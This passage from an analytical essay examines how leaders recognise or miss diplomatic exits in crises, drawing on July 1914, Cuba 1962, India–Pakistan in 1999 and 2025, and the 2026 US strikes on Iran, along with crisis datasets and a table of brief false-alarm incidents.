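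The proposal would have given Austria a visible success and left Serbia in existence. But Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, asks who could have guaranteed that the rest of Europe would stand by while Austrian troops occupied Belgrade, and when the occupation was supposed to happen. For centuries Austrian armies had crossed the Danube to take the city quickly, but, as Rauchensteiner also points out, the 1914 war plan sent the main forces into Serbia from Bosnia, to the west, through forested mountains and gorges. The invasion did not begin until 12 August. The Kaiser and Grey had therefore based their exit on an operation the Austrian army had not planned. Belgrade was close enough that the army might have improvised one if somebody in Vienna had wanted it.

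### Two messages to Vienna

Bethmann changed course on the night of 29 July. At about 3 a.m. on the 30th he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution and refused to let it drag Germany "wantonly" into a world war. Historians disagree about why. In an essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg argues that Bethmann was reacting to news of Russia's partial mobilisation against Austria. Mombauer attributes the change to Britain's warning that it would probably join a European war, and considers his appeal too late and too weak.

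The German ambassador gave Bethmann's message to Count Berchtold, the Austrian foreign minister, over breakfast. That afternoon Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, sent Vienna the opposite advice. He urged Austria to mobilise at once against Russia and promised that Germany would follow. Bethmann apparently didn't know that Moltke was contradicting him. According to the memoirs of Conrad von Hötzendorf, Moltke's Austrian counterpart, Berchtold asked the next morning who was in charge in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann.

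Moltke's telegram made it easier for Austria to refuse, but the Austrian ministers also had their own reasons. In Martel's account of their meeting on 31 July, Berchtold told them that occupying Belgrade would be of no use. He expected Russia to pose as Serbia's saviour and the Serbs to attack again in two or three years, when Austria would be in a worse position. He proposed a courteous reply to Britain that conceded nothing, and the ministers agreed.

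Vienna's leaders had recognised the exit and had time to use it, since the invasion was almost two weeks away. They turned it down because they preferred a war with Serbia to a gain in prestige. By the definition used earlier, the exit was therefore never quite open. Germany might have opened it by threatening to withdraw its support, which would have made war much less attractive to Vienna. Bethmann came close to making that threat in his 3 a.m. message, but he suspended a further appeal late the following evening, after the General Staff warned him about military preparations in Russia.

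### Russia mobilises

The Russian government decided on 24 and 25 July to prepare for war, and began early on the 26th. The Tsar added "and Baltic" by hand to the proposal for a partial mobilisation, so that it covered the Baltic fleet as well as the Black Sea fleet. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) quotes the Italian historian Luigi Albertini's observation that no minister pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian Baltic fleet was no match for the German navy. But when Bethmann asked the Kaiser to leave the German fleet in Norwegian waters, the Kaiser replied that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits into the Baltic within sixteen hours, and ordered his ships home.

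Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped that a partial mobilisation would put pressure on Austria without threatening Germany. The army had no plan for one, and its staff warned that improvising it would disrupt a general mobilisation if Russia needed one later. Ministers had therefore counted for days on an intermediate step that the army was not ready to carry out, but they learned of the problem before making their final choice. On the evening of 29 July the Tsar cancelled an order for general mobilisation just before his officers were to telegraph it to the army, and allowed only the partial one.

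At 3 p.m. on 30 July Sazonov persuaded the Tsar to change his mind again, arguing that war was almost inevitable because Germany was determined to have it. By Martel's account, the decree for general mobilisation followed at 5 p.m. Sazonov deliberately closed the Tsar's exit by telling the chief of staff to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the Tsar could not reverse himself a second time.

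But Sazonov didn't know that Bethmann had told Austria that morning to accept mediation. He concluded that the exit was closed, and acted on that belief, just when Germany was trying hardest to open it. Schelling's two bargainers make the same mistake when each signs before the other's letter arrives.

For most of the following day, several people worked on an exit that Russia's decree had probably closed. Shortly before midnight on 30 July, a telegram from King George V reached the Kaiser at Potsdam, suggesting that Austria might be satisfied with Belgrade and some neighbouring territory. The Kaiser was pleased that this matched his own proposal. He sent his brother to Berlin to tell Bethmann, who heard the news at 1:15 a.m., and planned to answer the King in the morning. The General Staff had unconfirmed reports of Russia's general mobilisation overnight, but Berlin could confirm it only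 shortly before noon on 31 July, about twenty hours after the decree.

In a telegram on 31 July, Grey went further than before, saying that if Germany made a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. This might have given all the continental powers a strong reason to compromise, but the exit he was offering had already closed without his knowing it. Albertini thought that Grey had probably not even drafted the telegram when the news from Russia reached Berlin.

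These are good examples of unnoticed closure, but they do not show that better communications would have prevented the war. If the Kaiser had heard about the decree at once, he would have had less hope for the King's proposal, but Austria's ministers would still have rejected it at their meeting. It might have helped more if Sazonov had seen Bethmann's message before he went to the Tsar. He would have found it harder to argue that Germany was set on war, though he might also have taken the message for a trick.

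### The plan to seize Liège

Late in the afternoon of 31 July, Conrad telephoned Berlin to explain that Austria was mobilising as a precaution and did not intend to declare war on Russia. The two armies could have faced each other across the frontier while the diplomats kept talking. Martel writes that this prospect terrified Moltke, who asked whether Austria meant to abandon Germany.

Moltke had good reason to be alarmed. His war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could field its full army, so he could not wait while Russia mobilised. The plan also required German troops to capture the Belgian city of Liège in the first days of mobilisation. Moltke had dropped an earlier scheme to march through the Netherlands, and most of his right wing had to pass through a narrow gap that the forts of Liège guarded. To take the railways there intact, about six brigades were to attack before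 the rest of the army had assembled. German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August, the third day of mobilisation.

Other armies could mobilise and then wait, but Germany's could wait only two or three days without upsetting its own plan. Historians who follow Gerhard Ritter's work on German war planning think Bethmann learned about the Liège operation only on 31 July. He already knew the army would march through Belgium. Moltke had drafted the demand for free passage on 26 July, according to Rauchensteiner. But the civilians apparently hadn't known how early the attack had to come.

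On 1 August the Tsar telegraphed the Kaiser that he understood why Germany had to mobilise. He asked the Kaiser to promise, as he himself had, that this did not mean war and that the two of them would go on negotiating. The Kaiser could not have made that promise without abandoning the attack on Liège, which the Tsar knew nothing about.

The German mobilisation plan is the closest the July crisis comes to a textbook case of an exit closed by a detail that only specialists knew. In principle, Russia and Austria could mobilise without fighting, and the Tsar recognised this option, but the German plan made it unusable. The closure was partly foreseeable, however, even without knowledge of the plan's details. Bethmann had already declared that "mobilization means war", and on 29 July he had warned Russia that further mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too.

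Bethmann's ignorance may have mattered more before the crisis than during it. If the chancellor had known in 1913 that the General Staff was writing a plan that left only a couple of days for diplomacy, he could have demanded a different one. By the afternoon of 31 July, he could only have asked Moltke to give up the plan the army had prepared for, a day before the army put it into effect.

The railways surprised soldiers too. Austria could send its reserve army against either Serbia or Russia, and Rauchensteiner notes that until a certain point it could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time. Conrad sent the army towards Serbia. When he asked on 31 July to redirect it, his railway officers told him that this would cause chaos. Many of the troops travelled to the Serbian front and then had to come back across the empire to fight Russia.

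### The Kaiser tries to turn the army round

According to Martel, the Kaiser signed the German mobilisation order at 5 p.m. on 1 August. Soon afterwards, he received a telegram from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, reporting that Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia.

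Moltke replied that this was impossible. He said that an army of a million men could not be improvised, and that trying would leave him with a disorderly mob with no supplies. The General Staff had stopped preparing a separate eastern deployment in 1913. Hermann von Staabs, who had run its railway section, took Moltke's claim as an insult to his department. After the war he published a book to show that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by the middle of August. He had a reputation to defend, and nobody ever tested his timetable.

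The Kaiser could still stop troops who had not yet moved. A division was due to enter Luxembourg at 7 p.m., and he had an aide telephone an order to hold it back. A small detachment had already crossed and seized a railway station, and the army recalled it. The Kaiser and Moltke agreed to complete the deployment in the west and move troops east later.

Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey, who had not offered to guarantee French neutrality. That same day, Grey told the French ambassador that Germany seemed willing to leave France alone if France stayed neutral, and that France must decide for itself without counting on British help. France had no intention of abandoning Russia. Late that night King George telegraphed that there must have been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke go ahead.

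The exit the Kaiser thought he saw therefore never existed, and it would at most have spared him a war in the west, since he still meant to fight Russia. Moltke was probably right that he could not turn the army round in a day, but holding it at the frontier was much easier, and his officers did so within hours. Leaders who ask only for the difficult change may be told that nothing can be done, and so miss an exit they could have used.

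### Overtaken by events, or willing to take the risk

The leaders' own writings from the time give a good deal of support to the view that timetables overtook them. Holsti studied messages among top officials by coding and counting the statements in them, a method called content analysis. He took the messages from official collections compiled from the Austrian, British, French, German and Russian archives by the 1930s. He divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of material, then compared the month up to 28 July with the final week.

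In the final week the leaders referred to time pressure more often. They also tended to describe their own course as forced and to assume that the other side could still choose. The Kaiser told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster. Grey wrote that France did not want to join the war but had to because of its alliance. Holsti compared the two monarchs' assertions to Schelling's tactic of leaving the opponent the last clear chance to avert disaster, except that each monarch thought the other had it. Leaders also increasingly expected a sudden crushing blow, which no army in 1914 could deliver. Van Evera (1984) traces such fears to a widespread pre-war belief that attackers would have the advantage, although new weapons favoured defenders.

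Holsti also examined whether the volume of telegrams overloaded the people reading them, but he had no settled measure of overload. His counts show that leaders felt rushed, but not that they missed an exit as a result. Some leaders also had reasons to claim they had no choice, although Holsti found much the same pattern in their most private papers.

The American political scientist Jack Levy argued that organisational routines limited leaders' choices in July 1914. Military staffs spent years preparing one mobilisation plan, so a government that wanted a different one during the crisis found that none existed. Levy used published documents and historians' accounts to analyse what each government wanted and what constrained it. He concluded that the alliances, each government's interests and its problems at home had already made war likely when the Archduke died. In his view, leaders had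 a little room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on, and the mobilisation timetables narrowed their choices further.

Trachtenberg thinks the leaders knew what they were doing. In a 1990 article he argued that both the Russians and the Germans understood that general mobilisation would lead to war. In his 2017 essay he adds that the Russians tried to keep their first preparations secret, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought them harmless. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian mobilisation section, wrote that the war was already decided after the ministers met on 24 July. Trachtenberg thinks this may be too extreme, and Dobrorolsky published his recollection nine years later.

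He relies largely on the same published collections as Holsti, so the two disagree mainly about how to read them. He also uses Ulrich Trumpener's research on German military intelligence. Trumpener found that the army in Berlin had more and better information about Russia's preparations than appears in the diplomatic collections. This counts against the view that the generals pressed for action only because of their timetable, since they were also reacting to what Russia was doing. A count of diplomatic messages therefore leaves out much of what the soldiers knew and the civilians may not have known.

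Few historians now accept that Europe slid into war by accident. Mombauer quotes Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig, who wrote in 2003 that the idea of an unintended "slide" was sharply opposed to the evidence. She argues that not everyone wanted to prevent a war, and that some governments preferred the risk of one to a loss of status. Historians agree much less about who was most responsible. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* spreads the responsibility widely, while Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who responded to Trachtenberg's essay, place most of it on Germany. If Copeland is right that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, it had no use for an exit. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, published by 1914-1918-online, observes that each consensus on the question has been fragile and short-lived.

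Trachtenberg accepts as largely correct the view that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that would normally have ended in an agreement. He thinks Russia moved too fast militarily, Britain moved too slowly in its diplomacy, and Germany took a settlement seriously only at the very end. But he points out that the negotiations became serious only because the danger of war was real, and that Russia's earlier military measures had helped to make it real. On this argument, a slower mobilisation would have given Bethmann more time to restrain Austria, but he might also have started trying later. Trachtenberg is also astonished at how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement, including how to satisfy Austria while preserving Serbia's sovereignty. Nobody had worked that out by 1 August, and it isn't clear that anyone could have.

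## Crises that lasted days or weeks

When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, President Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War started. According to his brother Robert, he did not want anyone to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. Unlike the leaders of July 1914, he had almost a week to think before his opponent knew there was a crisis.

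### Cuba: a week to think

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy's aides showed him U-2 spy plane photographs of nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. That day, he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites. By the 20th he had settled on a naval blockade, and he announced it on television on the 22nd, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. He later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

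Secrecy during this delay let Kennedy drop the idea of an air strike without anyone accusing him of retreating. He had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September not to put such missiles in Cuba, but he made no new threat during the six days his advisers argued, so he took no public step in Fearon's terms. His main deadline was technical, because Soviet crews were getting the missiles ready to fire.

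The quarantine came into force on the morning of 24 October. Unlike an air strike, it let Khrushchev respond before anyone fired, by stopping his ships or turning them round. Kennedy also slowed its enforcement. By Robert Kennedy's account, the British ambassador suggested intercepting ships 500 miles from Cuba instead of 800, to give Moscow more time, and the president agreed. Some historians doubt that the navy ever moved the line. On the 25th Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through. The first ship the navy boarded, on the 26th, was a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter that nobody expected to be carrying missiles.

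On 23 October, Khrushchev had already made a conciliatory move of his own by ordering most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back. Kennedy and his advisers did not know this the next morning, when they were waiting for a clash at the quarantine line. The journalist Michael Dobbs later reconstructed the ships' positions and found that the *Kimovsk*, which was carrying missiles, had turned round about a day earlier and was hundreds of miles away. The Americans' recognition time was therefore about a day. The delay did no harm because they had not planned anything irreversible in the meantime.

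### Two letters, a plane and a trade

On Friday 26 October, Soviet officials gave the American embassy in Moscow a long private letter from Khrushchev. He suggested that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the reason for the Soviet weapons there would disappear. He compared the two governments to people pulling on the ends of a knotted rope and wrote, in a passage that Williams and Adamopoulos quote, "let us take measures to untie that knot". The embassy received the letter at about 10 a.m. Washington time. Its staff had to translate it and cable it in sections, and the last section reached the State Department at about nine that evening, around eleven hours after the letter was delivered.

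The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, in which Khrushchev also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. This one reached Washington almost at once. Some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether hardliners had overruled Khrushchev. Kennedy thought most people would regard the swap as fair, but several advisers argued that Turkey and other allies would see it as a betrayal.

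During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev could send Kennedy an offer privately through a slow channel or broadcast it by radio. Using the radio saved most of a day, but it made the offer public, so Kennedy could not accept it as it stood without his allies and voters seeing him give in.

Around midday on Saturday, October 27, 1962, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the site responsible if a U-2 was shot down. The Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow, but nobody in Washington knew that, and the attack looked like a deliberate escalation. Kennedy decided to wait. If he had turned the earlier agreement into a standing order, American planes might have attacked Soviet troops that afternoon, while he and Khrushchev were looking for a way to end the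 crisis.

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, argued that day that Khrushchev could back down if he could say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. That evening President Kennedy sent a reply that accepted the main terms of the first letter and left out the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy then told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that those missiles would be gone within four or five months, but Moscow must keep this secret. He wanted an answer the next day. The president had another exit in reserve, which his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987. The secretary-general of the United Nations would have publicly proposed the missile trade, so that the president could agree to a request from the UN instead of a demand from Khrushchev.

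Khrushchev accepted on Sunday morning, Washington time, and had Radio Moscow broadcast his reply instead of waiting for the diplomatic cables. He apparently hurried because he had heard that Kennedy was about to speak on television and feared an announcement of war. The broadcast did not mention the Jupiter missiles. Historians who have worked with Soviet records think he was already prepared to withdraw when Dobrynin's report of the secret offer arrived, so the trade may have made withdrawal more comfortable without causing it.

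About two days passed between the embassy's receipt of the first letter and the broadcast that ended the crisis. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start bombing by Monday. Delivering the first letter took about a sixth of the time available, which was inconvenient but not disastrous. If military events had moved ten times faster and the cables had not, the letter would have arrived after the bombing began.

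### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several times since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and outsiders have often helped them to stop. During the Kargil War of 1999, Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington to see President Clinton on 4 July. According to Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who took the notes, Clinton had warned him not to come unless he was ready to withdraw. Sharif went home with one face-saving promise, that Clinton would take a personal interest in getting the two countries to resume talks. Clinton kept India's prime minister informed by telephone and asked him for no concession. Indian troops were also retaking the heights by then, so Sharif was giving up ground he was already losing. Even so, the withdrawal permanently damaged his relations with the army, which overthrew him that October.

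On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. At about 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps.

The Indian government announced at once that the strikes were measured and non-escalatory, and that they had avoided Pakistan's military facilities. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, later said that he had tried to explain this to his Pakistani counterpart. The Pakistanis, he said, brusquely turned him down and told him that a severe response was inevitable. The restraint seems to have been costly. An Indian defence attaché later said that his country had lost aircraft because the government had forbidden its pilots to attack Pakistani military bases or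 air defences. (The Indian embassy complained that reporters had taken him out of context.)

By Kydd's standard, such a sacrifice should be convincing, because a government planning a wider war would not have sent its pilots past working air defences. But Pakistan's leaders could have understood India's signal that the attack was over and still not have wanted to stop. Indian missiles had hit Punjab, Pakistan's political heartland, and Pakistan reported civilian deaths. Its leaders had promised their public revenge, and they were still bound by that promise even if they knew India had finished.

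India and Pakistan may still have had an exit on 7 May. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, which its government could have presented as sufficient revenge. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that day that Pakistan would end the confrontation if India backed down, and Indian officials said they would not escalate unless Pakistan did. These stated positions were compatible, but neither government acted on the other's offer.

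Over the next two nights the signals became harder to read. India accused Pakistan of sending hundreds of drones against its towns and bases, and attacked Pakistani air-defence radars in return. Pakistan denied some of the attacks India attributed to it. A government cannot easily show restraint in an attack it denies making, so each side could see little of any limits the other was observing.

The American government was slow to get involved. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance said that the fighting was fundamentally none of America's business. The next day he called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly because new intelligence had alarmed the White House. Early on 10 May, India struck Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called Pakistan's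 army chief, and Pakistan's foreign minister said on television that his country would consider stopping if India stopped.

At 3:35 that afternoon, Indian time, Pakistan's director general of military operations called General Ghai, and they agreed to cease fire at five o'clock. They had 85 minutes to get orders to forces along a very long front. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the firing stopped overnight.

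The two generals could have agreed on this by telephone three days earlier. Ghai tried to explain India's limits at the start, but the Pakistanis rebuffed him. When they called on the 10th, the two sides agreed to a ceasefire within minutes. Communications had not improved in between, but Pakistan had hit back, India had shown that it could reach Pakistan's main air bases, and both governments could claim a victory. On this reading, the fighting opened the exit, which means escalation can open exits as well as close them. It was also a very dangerous way to open one, since both armies could easily have gone further on the night of the 9th.

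India and Pakistan have never agreed on who deserves credit for the ceasefire. President Trump announced it before either government did and said that the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. Modi told Trump in June that the two armies had arranged it directly, at Pakistan's request. Each account suits the government that gives it, because Pakistan has long wanted outside mediation over Kashmir and India has long rejected it. Williams and Adamopoulos thought Trump was trying to position his country as a mediator but that the choice belonged to the leaders in New Delhi and Islamabad. Both accounts could be largely true. American calls may have persuaded Pakistan's generals to call India, and India's air strikes may have made them willing to listen to the Americans.

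### Iran: an exit seen and declined?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days earlier, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had been in Geneva with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, for a third round of talks on Iran's nuclear programme. Oman was mediating, and the parties had arranged for technical experts to meet in Vienna on 2 March.

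Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, describes the Iranian proposal based on officials' accounts. Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years, then resume at up to 20 percent, on a scale it said it needed for research reactors. Weapons need about 90 percent, and the 2015 nuclear deal had allowed 3.67 percent. Iran would accumulate no enriched uranium gas and would accept broad international inspection. Araghchi later confirmed that Iran had also offered to dilute its existing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

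The Americans wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran International quotes the White House press secretary as saying that the United States offered to lift sanctions, supply nuclear fuel and support a joint civil nuclear programme if Iran permanently dismantled its enrichment plants. Iran refused, and its negotiators called the offer of free fuel an assault on their dignity.

Each side had therefore turned down the other's terms, but Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, was sure there was room for a compromise. He flew to Washington, and in CBS News' *Omani Foreign Minister Badr Albusaidi tells "Face the Nation" a U.S.-Iran deal*, an interview from Friday 27 February, he says that both sides are serious and could agree on the broad terms the next day, with about three months to put them into effect. As a mediator, he had every reason to sound hopeful the day before a possible war.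 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was also at the talks and was much more guarded. Asked in CBS News' *International Atomic Energy Agency Director-General Rafael Grossi on "Face the Nation"* (2026) whether a real deal had been possible, he answers "maybe". He says there was a discussion but no agreement, and that the experts were going to Vienna because the parties disagreed on what many of the proposals meant.

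Reports of a British view are weaker evidence. Arab News repeats a Guardian story that Britain's national security adviser, Jonathan Powell, attended the last round of talks and thought Iran's offer was significant enough to prevent a rush to war. *UK security adviser was not part of final US-Iran talks* (MacAskill and Piper, 2026) reports that a British government spokesperson denied he was there. The denial did not cover his opinion of the offer.

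### How each side read the talks

The American envoys thought Iran was stalling. According to officials cited in The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026), Iran failed to deliver a written proposal before the third round, then produced a document of about half a dozen pages and would not let the Americans take it home. Witkoff also believed that Iran was secretly hoarding fuel at a research reactor in Tehran. Davenport says the inspectors had known about this fuel all along. There were 45.5 kilograms of it, about seven or eight years' supply, in a form that posed less of a risk than gas. She thinks Witkoff misunderstood the technology and so misjudged Iran's good faith. Grossi's comments partly support both Witkoff and Davenport. He found the reactor's output of medical isotopes very limited and called 20 percent "a lot of enrichment" for talks that had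 assumed little or none. But he had seen no organised weapons programme.

Arvia's ministers had the same problem with Belden's guns. A country playing for time would make an inflated opening offer and argue about the details, but so would a country that wanted a deal and expected to bargain. The proposal was therefore weak evidence either way. The Vienna meeting, four days after the Geneva round, was a way to get better evidence.

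Trump's envoys did not tell him that a deal with Iran was impossible. According to one official cited in The Times of Israel, Kushner said they could probably get an improved version of the 2015 agreement, but it would take months. Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) gives a blunter account, in which the envoys promised to fight for a deal if Trump wanted one but said the Iranians would not make one that satisfied him. In both accounts, Trump knew about this exit option and roughly what it would require in time and concessions.

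Events had not overtaken Trump, either. According to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reconstruction by New York Times reporters, several advisers said he had effectively decided on war weeks earlier and had only the date left to choose. On 26 February the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told him he had until four o'clock the next afternoon to give the order. Trump gave it 22 minutes before that deadline, adding "No aborts", and the bombs fell about eleven hours later.

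The diplomatic exit closed early because the targets of the attack would soon disperse. On 23 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called Trump to say that Khamenei and his closest advisers would be meeting above ground on Saturday morning. Axios reports that the original plan was to attack in late March or early April, which would have given the negotiators at least another three or four weeks. That would have been enough time by Albusaidi's estimate of how quickly they could settle the broad terms, but not by Kushner's.

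Time was short, and any exit also had to suit the governments of the United States, Iran and Israel. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Netanyahu wanted any agreement to end enrichment, restrict Iran's missiles and stop its support for armed groups abroad. Trump could have signed a weaker agreement, but only by overruling Netanyahu, with whom he was planning the attack.

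Iran's leaders seem to have thought they had more time. Araghchi was optimistic after the Geneva talks, and Khamenei kept to his usual meeting instead of going to his bunker. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) reports that American officials said they had explicitly warned the Iranians of military strikes unless there was real progress very quickly. Davenport thinks that either Iran misjudged how long it had to negotiate or Witkoff failed to make this clear. The Americans had also given Iran reasons to misjudge the time it had. Although they already suspected there was no deal, they went to the last round of talks, which kept the Iranians believing in diplomacy. Trump also said little about Iran in his State of the Union address so as not to alarm Khamenei.

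Trump saw the exit and declined it because he preferred a war that he expected to be quick. Leaders in Tehran largely did not notice that it had closed, and Albusaidi was still asking for more time on the afternoon when Trump gave the order. But it is not clear that Iran would have used better information. An Israeli intelligence official told Axios that Trump would have stopped the attack if Iran had given him what he wanted, and Davenport, who blames the Americans, thinks that only complete capitulation was likely to have averted it. Both accounts imply that Iran would have had to give in, which it had refused to do for twenty years. No one knows whether its leaders would have done so on 27 February if they had known about the bombers.

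Nearly all of the American account comes from officials who were justifying the war, often anonymously, after it had begun, and Axios says it could not immediately verify what they said. But they had no obvious reason to invent Kushner's statement that a deal was probably available, since it weakens their case.

The attack also made later exits harder to recognise. The United States had now bombed Iran during negotiations twice in nine months, so Iran had less reason to take an American offer of talks as a sign that Washington wanted a deal. Araghchi said in March, "We were talking with them when they decided to attack us" (Dawn, *Iran FM sees no reason for talks*, 2026). The two sides reached a conditional ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June. In early December, talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and Araghchi was saying there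 was no trust (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

### Counting crises

Historians choose crises like Cuba because they are dramatic, so a handful of them cannot show how often leaders find an exit. Larger samples help but have their own problems. *Searching for an Exit* (2019) covers over 1,000 foreign policy crises between 1918 and 2015, counting each state's crisis separately, and finds that negotiation was less likely in complex, high-stakes and especially violent ones. The study suggests that negotiation may be ill-suited to severe crises, but a crisis may also have turned violent because nobody negotiated.

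Observers can also easily overestimate how much negotiating helps. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, half are mild and half are severe. Leaders negotiate in 80 percent of the mild crises and 30 percent of the severe ones. Negotiating has no effect, so 5 percent of mild crises and 50 percent of severe ones end in war whether or not leaders negotiate. War would then follow 17 percent of the crises with negotiations and 40 percent of those without. Someone looking only at these totals would conclude that negotiating cuts the risk of war by more than half.

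In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) divided written histories of 475 crises into steps. Each step was a sentence that reported at least one relevant event, and human experts and a language model classified the events. The median crisis had 13 steps. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the number of remaining steps from the events so far, and tested it on crises not used in training. For the Cuban Missile Crisis, the model's initial forecast was about ten more steps. The forecast fell as ships withdrew and mediators appeared, and jumped when a U-2 was shot down.

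Mediation and unconditional offers tended to come shortly before a crisis ended, while ultimatums, mobilisations and new alliances tended to come earlier. Battles, retreats and large changes of territory were also signs that a crisis would end soon. Douglass and colleagues think this fits the bargaining theory of war, in which fighting shows both sides who is likely to win. The four-day crisis between India and Pakistan fits the theory too. However, this measure does not distinguish crises that ended through an exit from those that ended because one side lost.

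The researchers stress that their results are correlations. Mediation may come late because mediators succeed, because they arrive when the parties are already tired, or because historians put mediation in the last paragraph. The data also measure the progress of a crisis in sentences rather than hours, so they cannot show whether fast crises leave leaders less time to find a way out. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, may take up more sentences than a year-long crisis that interested historians less.

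Besides finding in favour of combining firmness with flexibility, Danilovic and Clare report that firmness alone gave a state no substantial advantage, whether one side or both relied on it. The successful combinations did not have to follow a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. Kennedy's quarantine and his secret promise about Turkey were a combination of this kind. One reason for caution is that anyone classifying an old crisis usually knows how it ended. Kennedy's delays look flexible partly because there was no war, and a coder might have called them dithering if war had followed.

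Wars that start because each side fears the other is about to attack, as in Schelling's game, are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that in three of 67 interstate wars since 1816, the attacker struck mainly because it expected an attack very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. This is strong evidence against the idea that fear of a first strike commonly leads governments into war. It is weaker evidence about the loss of exits in general, because a misread offer or a mobilisation timetable can also remove an exit without either side striking first out of fear. The rare cases can also be enormous, as the First World War was.

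His count depends on judging why a government attacked, and governments' own explanations are not reliable. Trump said in March 2026 that he had thought Iran was going to attack first, but his advisers said he had decided to attack weeks earlier. Only a researcher who believed Trump would add the war to the list as a fourth preemptive war.

### Crises that never enter the data

Crisis datasets seldom include disputes that two foreign ministers settle in one conversation, so they miss the easiest exits and make exits look harder to find than they are. Large samples also tend to undercount exits that closed before anyone noticed them, even if such closures are common. This opposite error is more worrying here. It arises because researchers can code an offer only if somebody recorded it, and an exit that closed unnoticed may leave nothing in the archives.

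Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, list such selection effects among the field's standard difficulties. They also argue that nuclear crises differ in how much either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and in how much control leaders have over events. These differences would explain why studies that pool the crises reach contradictory results. If they are right, an average over Cuba, Kargil and a quiet dispute over a submarine base may not describe any of the three.

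None of these crises has ended in nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence that leaders are good at finding exits under pressure than people sometimes assume. If there have been twenty independent crises with the same risk, twenty peaceful endings would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of nuclear war as high as 14 percent in each. The record may also be skewed toward peaceful endings, because a nuclear war could have left fewer researchers to study it.

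The recorded length and outcome of a crisis also depend on when a coder decides it began and ended. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 and the war of 2026 could count as two crises or as one with a long pause. If the second began with the attack on 28 February and ended with the ceasefire of 8 April, it lasted under six weeks and the two sides found an exit. If it began with the American military build-up in January and includes the strikes the two sides were still exchanging in December, it lasted most of a year and they had not found an exit.

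## Alarms and encounters that lasted minutes

Kennedy's advisers still had time to decide what to do when they learned, a day late, that Soviet ships had turned round. A watch officer or a missile crew may have only minutes or seconds, and their exit option is usually just to hold fire. The table compares five well-known cases.

| Case | Time available | What people saw | Who could stop the action | Contrary evidence that reached them |
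|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | About 6 minutes to the all-clear | A large Soviet missile attack | Duty officers, then the president | Satellites and radars had seen no launches |
| Soviet warning bunker, September 1983 | A few minutes | Five American missiles | The watch officer's superiors | The attack was oddly small, and nobody could see a rocket plume |
| USS *Vincennes*, July 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | An Iranian fighter diving at the ship | The captain | The ship's computer showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
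| Tehran, January 2020 | 43 seconds | A cruise missile coming from the direction of Iraq | The operator, or his commanders if he could reach them | None that he is known to have noticed |
| Pakistan, March 2022 | 7 minutes of flight, then days | A fast missile from India | Pakistan's commanders and government | It came alone and did not explode |

### Two attacks that never happened

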